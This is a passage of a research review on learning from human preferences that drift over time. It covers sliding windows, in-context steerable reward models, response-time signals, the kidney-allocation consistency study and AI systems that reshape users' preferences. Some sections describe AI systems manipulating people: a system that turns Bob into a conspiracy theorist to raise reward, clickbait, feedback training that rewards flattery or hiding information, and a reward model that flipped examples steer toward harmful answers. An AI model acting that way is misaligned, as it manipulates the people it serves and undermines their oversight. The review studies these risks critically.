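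Other details weaken the case for step 4. Every method that learns online retrains its network on at most the 2,000 most recent results, so even the methods that keep all the evidence in A stop training on older results. The ten passes also repeat the same questions and answers, which wouldn't happen in real use. After one pass, PEARL was 1.3 points behind the no-bonus method when a quarter of the users had changed, had no significant lead when half had, and was 4.7 points ahead when three quarters had. In a test where ratings moved gradually during the first three passes, PEARL finished at 0.641 and the version without step 4 at 0.639, so almost all of PEARL's 3.6-point lead over the no-bonus method came from other parts of the algorithm.

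### Inferring current preferences from examples

Another approach puts recent comparisons in the model's input and leaves the trained weights unchanged. *Bayesian Preference Learning for Test-Time Steerable Reward Models* (Hong, Tang and Wang, 2026) trains a reward model to work this way. The model takes a few example comparisons that share some standard, followed by a new pair of answers, and outputs a predicted chance that one answer wins and a measure of confidence. Replacing the examples changes the standard without retraining.

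On RM-Bench, which tests how often reward models pick the better of two answers, the new model's accuracy rose from 60.5% with one example to 70.8% with 64. An ordinary reward model without examples scored 70.2%, so the examples only brought the new model level with it on a fixed standard. The new model has an advantage when the standard changes. When Hong and colleagues reversed the labels in the examples, the model, given enough of them, followed the reversed preference on up to 89% of new pairs, even when this meant favouring harmful or dishonest answers. Such a model adapts quickly, but whoever supplies the examples controls what it rewards.

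In another experiment, Hong and colleagues reversed the preference in only some of the examples and measured how often the model followed the reversed preference on new pairs. With 64 examples, that share differed from the share of reversed examples by about 8 percentage points on average. They didn't test preferences that drift over time, but if the result carries over, a person who changed their mind 16 comparisons ago would get predictions from 64 examples that follow the new preference on only about a quarter of the affected pairs. The number of examples acts as a window, and a designer choosing it faces the same tradeoff between noise and staleness.

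Sun, Xu and Wei (2026), in *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling*, argue that win-or-lose labels are not enough for this kind of adaptation. They analyse a simple one-layer model that multiplies each example by +1 or −1 according to its label, averages the results, and passes the average through a fixed matrix. The average is a nonlinear function of the person's true weights, and no single matrix can correct for this nonlinearity for everyone, so the predictions for some people stay wrong even with unlimited examples.

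Their remedy is to record how long people take to decide. In a standard model of decision-making, people choose faster when their preference is stronger. If the score difference doubles from 2 to 4, the chance of winning rises only from 88% to 98%, but the average label divided by the average response time doubles from 4 to 8. That ratio is proportional to the score difference, so a fixed matrix can recover the weights.

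Sun and colleagues' theorem covers only the one-layer model, although they describe adaptation from labels alone as impossible even for expressive models. Fitting a Bradley-Terry model to enough varied comparisons recovers the weights without response times, because it accounts for the curve relating preference strength to choice probability. Response times still helped when there were few examples. On simulated people unlike those in the training data, a version of GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, reached 69% accuracy with labels alone and 88% with response times. In a dataset of food choices by 42 people, with 16 examples per prediction, response times raised accuracy for held-out participants from 63% to 71%.

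These tests use new people with unfamiliar preferences, not the same people before and after a change. Response times would also be harder to interpret for long answers, where a choice may be slow only because there was a lot to read.

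## Applying these methods to people's changing judgements

Sliding windows and discount factors suit feedback that varies randomly around an average that shifts with outside events. People's answers can also change because they are tired, still working out what they think, or influenced by the system that learns from them. These causes call for different responses but are hard to distinguish from the answers alone.

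### Asking the same question again

In *Moral Change or Noise?*, Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) asked people to choose which of two imaginary patients should receive the only available kidney. Eight features described each patient, including years on the waiting list, number of dependants and past violent crimes. Participants made 60 comparisons in each of up to five sessions within about two weeks. Six comparisons appeared twice in every session, with the patients and features reordered each time so that participants wouldn't recognise the repeats. The results cover the 404 people who completed at least three sessions, about a third of those who passed the attention checks.

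When people were given the same comparison repeatedly, they departed from their usual answer 6–20% of the time on average. They did so more often when the comparison was hard and when they considered more features. Keswani and colleagues conclude that the changes are not just random noise. But the Bradley-Terry model, in which every choice is partly random, also predicts more changed answers when two options have nearly equal scores, so the link with difficulty doesn't rule out chance.

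They also fitted a separate model to each person's answers from each session and compared the models' predictions on 10,000 random comparisons. The more time had passed between two sessions, the less their models agreed. The rank correlation was −0.12, so elapsed time accounts for only about 1% of the variation in agreement. This trend is still better evidence of real change than the disagreement itself, because random answers at a constant rate would lower agreement equally at every time gap.

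Splitting people at the median on both measures gives four groups.

| Answers to repeats | Session models | People | Change over the sessions |
|---|---|---|---|
| stable | stable | 147 | relied more and more on the feature that mattered most to them |
| stable | unstable | 49 | the same, but started with more complex decision rules |
| unstable | stable | 55 | little change, used many features throughout |
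| unstable | unstable | 153 | shifted a lot of weight between features |

The evidence for the last group's shifts is weaker than it looks. Keswani and colleagues measure them with a running total, which can only grow from session to session. A model with eight weights fitted to 60 answers will also differ between sessions by chance, especially if the answers are noisy.

Predictions were worst for the least stable group. Models trained on one person's answers were wrong about 16 percentage points more often for this group than for the most stable one. The difference was 5 points for a version of GPT-2 trained on everyone's answers, though that model did worse than the single-person models for all four groups.

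The models also got worse with time, but this effect was smaller. According to a regression in the paper, a model trained on the first session makes errors on about 27% of the least stable group's comparisons soon after training and 31% about 240 comparisons later. For the most stable group, the error rate rises from about 15% to 17%. Discarding old answers could at best remove the few percentage points added over time, while most of the difference between the groups is there from the start.

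### When inconsistency is only noise

Suppose people's preferences stay fixed but a share p of their answers, chosen at random, are flipped. This is only an illustration, since Keswani and colleagues found that changed answers were concentrated on hard comparisons, and some may reflect real changes in preference.

If 60% of people prefer detailed answers to short ones and a fraction p = 20% of judgements are flips, detailed answers win only 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.2 = 56% of comparisons. The margin over 50% shrinks from 10 points to 6, a factor of 1 − 2p. The number of comparisons needed to detect a margin grows with its inverse square, so the learner needs 1/(1 − 2p)² times as many, which is about 1.3 times as many at p = 6% and 2.8 times as many at p = 20%.

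Flips also change the best window. They shrink the observed drift and the margin by the same factor. Once the learner corrects for this, the error from old comparisons is unchanged and only the noise is larger. Under steady drift, the best window therefore grows with the cube root of the number of comparisons needed. The table shows windows and errors relative to those of a learner that has no flips and uses the best window.

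| Share of flips | Comparisons needed | Best window | Error with the best window | Error with a quarter of the original window |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.4 |
| 6% | 1.3 | 1.09 | 1.09 | 1.6 |
| 20% | 2.8 | 1.41 | 1.41 | 2.3 |

A designer who sees that 20% of answers change might conclude that tastes are moving quickly and cut the window to a quarter of its length. If the changes are flips that don't reflect a change in taste, this makes the error about 64% larger than it needs to be, and the designer should lengthen the window instead.

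Repeated questions can help separate noise from change. If noise flips 10% of answers, two answers to the same question within one session disagree 2 × 0.1 × 0.9 = 18% of the time. If answers given weeks apart disagree 25% of the time, the extra 7 points suggest that about 11% of the underlying preferences have reversed. Reliably detecting a difference of this size takes about 540 pairs of each kind, so the method works for a large group but rarely for one person. The kidney study contains both kinds of pair, but its stability score combines them.

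### Converting the window into days

The window formula for a known rate of drift counts rounds, but people's tastes change over months and years. Suppose a service collects n comparisons a year and preferences drift by v a year, where v = 0.2 means that a win rate can move by 20 percentage points. The drift per comparison is v/n, so the best window is about K^(1/3) · (n/v)^(2/3) comparisons. Dividing by n gives

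K^(1/3) · n^(−1/3) · v^(−2/3) years.

The table uses three answer styles and v = 0.2. The last column adds up the noise and staleness terms, without constants.

| Comparisons a year | Window in comparisons | Window in days | Error per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 125 | 105 | 308 | 0.34 |
| 1,000 | 422 | 154 | 0.17 |
| 8,000 | 1,687 | 77 | 0.08 |
| 1,000,000 | 42,170 | 15 | 0.02 |

Eight times as much feedback halves both the window, measured in days, and the error. At this rate of drift, the learner can't track the tastes of someone who answers 125 comparisons a year (more than two a week), because an error of 0.34 is larger than most differences between styles.

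A service can pool the answers of many people, but the best window then depends on whether their tastes change together. If 1,000 people give 1,000 comparisons each and their tastes all move in the same direction, the table's last row applies and the best window is 15 days. If each person changes independently, most of the changes cancel out and the average moves only about 0.2/√1,000 ≈ 0.006 a year. The smaller drift exactly offsets the extra feedback, so the best window is 154 days, the same as for one person. The error is about 32 times smaller than for one person, but the estimate is of the average taste, which may not fit any individual.

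Estimating v is the hard part. The kidney study lasted about two weeks, which is too short to estimate a yearly rate, and the NS-DPO experiments used simulated drift. *Long-term Measurements* (2026) notes that current training methods use only people's immediate preferences and calls for preference datasets that cover longer periods.

### When ratings depend on what came before

The formulas also assume that preferences would have changed the same way whatever the learner had shown people. In *A Field Test of Bandit Algorithms for Recommendations*, Leqi, Zhou and colleagues (2023) tested a simpler assumption, that the average reward of each arm stays fixed. They paid online workers to read 50 comics from five series and rate each comic from 1 to 9. The 40 people in one group cycled through the series, while the 38 in another read ten comics from one series before moving on to the next. Both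 groups saw the same comics, so if the averages were fixed, the order shouldn't affect the average ratings.

The order in which people saw the comics seemed to affect their ratings even in sessions of less than 30 minutes. People who cycled through the series rated the liberal political comics 0.57 points higher, the conservative ones 0.45 points higher and the family comics 0.29 points higher than people who saw each series in a block. Differences for the other two series were not statistically significant. Daily comic readers preferred blocks by 0.39 to 0.69 points, while less frequent readers preferred cycling by 0.55 to 1.47 points.

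These differences are less certain than the paper's confidence intervals suggest. Leqi and colleagues calculated the intervals by resampling individual ratings, as if one person's ten ratings of a series were independent. The spread of participants' total scores implies a standard error of at least about 0.25 for a typical difference, nearly twice that implied by the intervals. A difference of 0.57 is only about two standard errors, and the smaller ones could easily be due to chance. The less frequent readers' preference for variety in political comics, with differences of 1.27 and 1.47, is harder to attribute to chance.

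Other participants got their comics from a bandit algorithm or chose the series themselves. The algorithm that explores for a while and then commits to one series had the highest total rating, but in a survey afterwards, 77% of its readers said that the comics had captured their preferences well, compared with 81% of the people who had chosen for themselves. This is weak evidence because the groups had only 39 and 74 people, respectively, and Leqi and colleagues call this part of their analysis exploratory.

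In *Bandit Learning with Delayed Impact of Actions*, Tang, Ho and Liu (2020) study problems where a learner's past choices change later rewards. For example, a group's ability to repay loans may depend on how often a bank has approved its applications. In their model, an arm's average reward depends on how often the learner has recently chosen it. They show that standard algorithms that ignore this effect, including UCB and Thompson sampling, have regret proportional to T compared with the best fixed mix of arms.

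Suppose detailed answers help 80% of users when the service rarely gives them, but people tire of them. If the service gives them a share p of the time, they help a fraction 0.8 − 0.4p of the users who receive them. Short answers always help half. A learner with up-to-date estimates keeps shifting towards detailed answers until both styles help half of users, at p = 3/4. With p = 3/8, the service would help about 55.6% of users overall, or about 560 more people in 10,000 rounds.

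Dynamic regret ranks these two policies in the wrong order. It is zero at p = 3/4, because the two styles are equally good at that moment. At p = 3/8, detailed answers help 65% of users, so each short answer adds 0.15 to the regret, which totals about 940 over 10,000 rounds. A shorter window can't solve this problem, because the estimates are already accurate.

The algorithm of Tang and colleagues keeps the same mix of choices for a whole phase, so that the effects of earlier choices can settle, and then compares the mixes. Its regret is of order K · T^(2/3), up to logarithmic factors, which matches their lower bound. This works when the effects of past choices fade. If a choice changes someone permanently, the learner can't test the alternative on that person afterwards.

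### When the learner changes what people want

In the example with detailed answers, more helpful answers are clearly better. It is harder to judge a system that changes people's standards for judging it. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote et al., 2024) models this with a person whose reward function depends on their state of mind and an AI system whose actions can change that state.

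In one example, a system can show Bob conspiracy theories or leave him alone. At first Bob hates them, so showing him one gives a reward of −100. But seeing it turns him into a conspiracy theorist, and after that each one gives a reward of 100. A system that maximises Bob's reward, judged by his preferences at each moment, will convert him whenever it plans more than two steps ahead.

Suppose being left alone is worth 0 to Bob at first. Over 1,000 rounds, a system that always shows him conspiracy theories collects a total reward of 99,800. Its dynamic regret is 100, all from the first round, because from then on it always does what Bob currently likes best. A system that always leaves him alone has a dynamic regret of 0. Both systems do almost perfectly by this measure, but Bob ends up a very different person under each. The regret bounds for changing rewards assume that the algorithm's choices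 don't cause the changes. Low regret against someone's current preferences doesn't show that the system's influence on those preferences was good.

A bandit algorithm doesn't plan ahead, so it wouldn't deliberately convert Bob, but it could still convert him by exploring. AdSwitch, for example, checks an arm by playing it several times in a row. In Bob's case, it would get one reward of −100 followed by rewards of 100, as if the arm had become the best.

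A system that considers only the next reward can also cause harm directly. Carroll and colleagues give the example of clickbait, which increases engagement now but makes users trust later recommendations less. A system that plans further ahead can learn to avoid clickbait, but it may also learn that slowly changing the user's preferences earns more reward. They conclude that no planning horizon reliably removes the incentive to influence people.

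They compare eight answers to the question of whose judgement should count.

| Objective | Judgement that counts | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | the person's at each moment | rewards changing people so that they are easier to please |
| Final reward | the person's at the end | ignores earlier objections completely |
| Initial reward | the person's at the start | can lock in early preferences |
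| Natural shifts | what the person's would have been without the AI | gives up improvements that the AI could help with |
| Constrained real-time reward | the person's at each moment, if the AI doesn't alter how preferences evolve | may allow almost no action |
| Myopic reward | the person's now, one step ahead | still allows clickbait |
| Privileged reward | one standard that the designer considers correct | someone has to choose it |
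| Unambiguous desirability | every state of mind the person could reach | may allow only inaction |

Memory length raises a similar problem. A learner that discounts old data very quickly soon optimises for whatever preferences it has produced, while one that never discounts can keep optimising for preferences people no longer hold. If Bob is already a conspiracy theorist when the system learns his preferences, maximising the initial reward means keeping him that way, even if he later changes his mind. Regular retraining may not help, because Bob will say he wants more conspiracy theories.

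Using someone's original preferences doesn't always protect the person from being changed either. Carroll and colleagues adapt another example from the philosopher Derek Parfit, in which a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet. His assistant encourages him, but he hates being a poet once he becomes one. If his original wishes are the standard, the assistant should keep encouraging him, although he is now unhappy at every step.

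Carroll and colleagues define influence as a departure from how a person's preferences would have changed without the system. To estimate this, a developer needs answers from similar people who didn't use the system, or from the same people before and after using it. *Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality* (2026) uses the second approach to test whether language models change people's moral judgements. Its 124 participants first judged a set of moral dilemmas. A week later, those assigned to a language model discussed 20 dilemmas with it. Two weeks after that, everyone again judged the dilemmas alone, so the researchers could see whether any shift had lasted.

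### Should recent answers count for more?

Son and colleagues, who developed NS-DPO, treat present preferences as the most important ones. They attribute changes in preferences to new information, shifts in social influences and culture, and changes in who answers the questions, and they model these changes as coming from outside the system. But a change in who answers can alter the recorded preferences without anyone changing their mind. If younger people label the later comparisons, discounting replaces the preferences of older labellers with those of younger people, which the developer may not intend.

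Later judgements may also be better than earlier ones. Keswani and colleagues note that people may begin with complicated decision rules and simplify them as they learn what matters to them, in which case their later answers reflect better-formed preferences. People may also learn how an answer worked out. *Stayin' Aligned Over Time* (Gebreegziabher, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a browser extension that asks people to rate a chatbot conversation when it ends, and again after a related event such as a travel booking. Over two weeks, eight people gave 71 follow-up ratings. When they revised their trust in an answer, they mostly lowered it, and they attributed this more to checking outcomes and outside sources than to the passage of time. The evidence is thin, since the change in trust had a p-value of 0.045 and trust was only one of six qualities that people rated. Anyone using a discounted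 algorithm would also have to decide whether to date a follow-up rating to the day of the conversation or the day of the rating.

The kidney study also suggests a reason not to favour recent judgements, because the people who relied increasingly on one feature may have been getting tired. If so, Keswani and colleagues argue, an AI system should follow the earlier judgements, which people made when they considered all the information. People also sometimes want their earlier preferences to take priority. Carroll and colleagues describe Alice, who asks her assistant to refuse any future requests for unhealthy food and later asks it to order fast food. A learner that favours recent feedback would order the food despite her earlier request.

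A further objection is that a system can influence people's judgements. Carroll and colleagues argue that an objective based on people's final judgements places no limit on how the system changes them. They see the standard form of reinforcement learning from human feedback as close to this objective, because people judge answers after reading them, which can reward flattery or hiding information. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) notes that personalised assistants also aim to satisfy the user's current preferences, as inferred by the system. According to *Constructive Alignment* (2026), developers should measure and govern how AI systems shape what people come to want, because matching existing preferences ignores that influence.

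Much of this disagreement is about why people's answers changed. If someone has learned something or thought harder, recent answers deserve more weight. If they are tired or answering at random, a longer memory or a method designed for noisy labels is better. If the system itself caused the change, neither the old nor the new answers are enough to decide what it should do. Discounting weights an answer only by its age, so it can't distinguish these cases.

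Keswani and colleagues conclude that choices alone don't show why a person changed, even when the same person answers over several sessions. They suggest also asking people for their reasons, but self-reports have problems too. When participants scored how much each feature had influenced them, the scores differed most from the fitted models among the people who answered most consistently. These people seemed to rely on only a few features but reported that many more had mattered.
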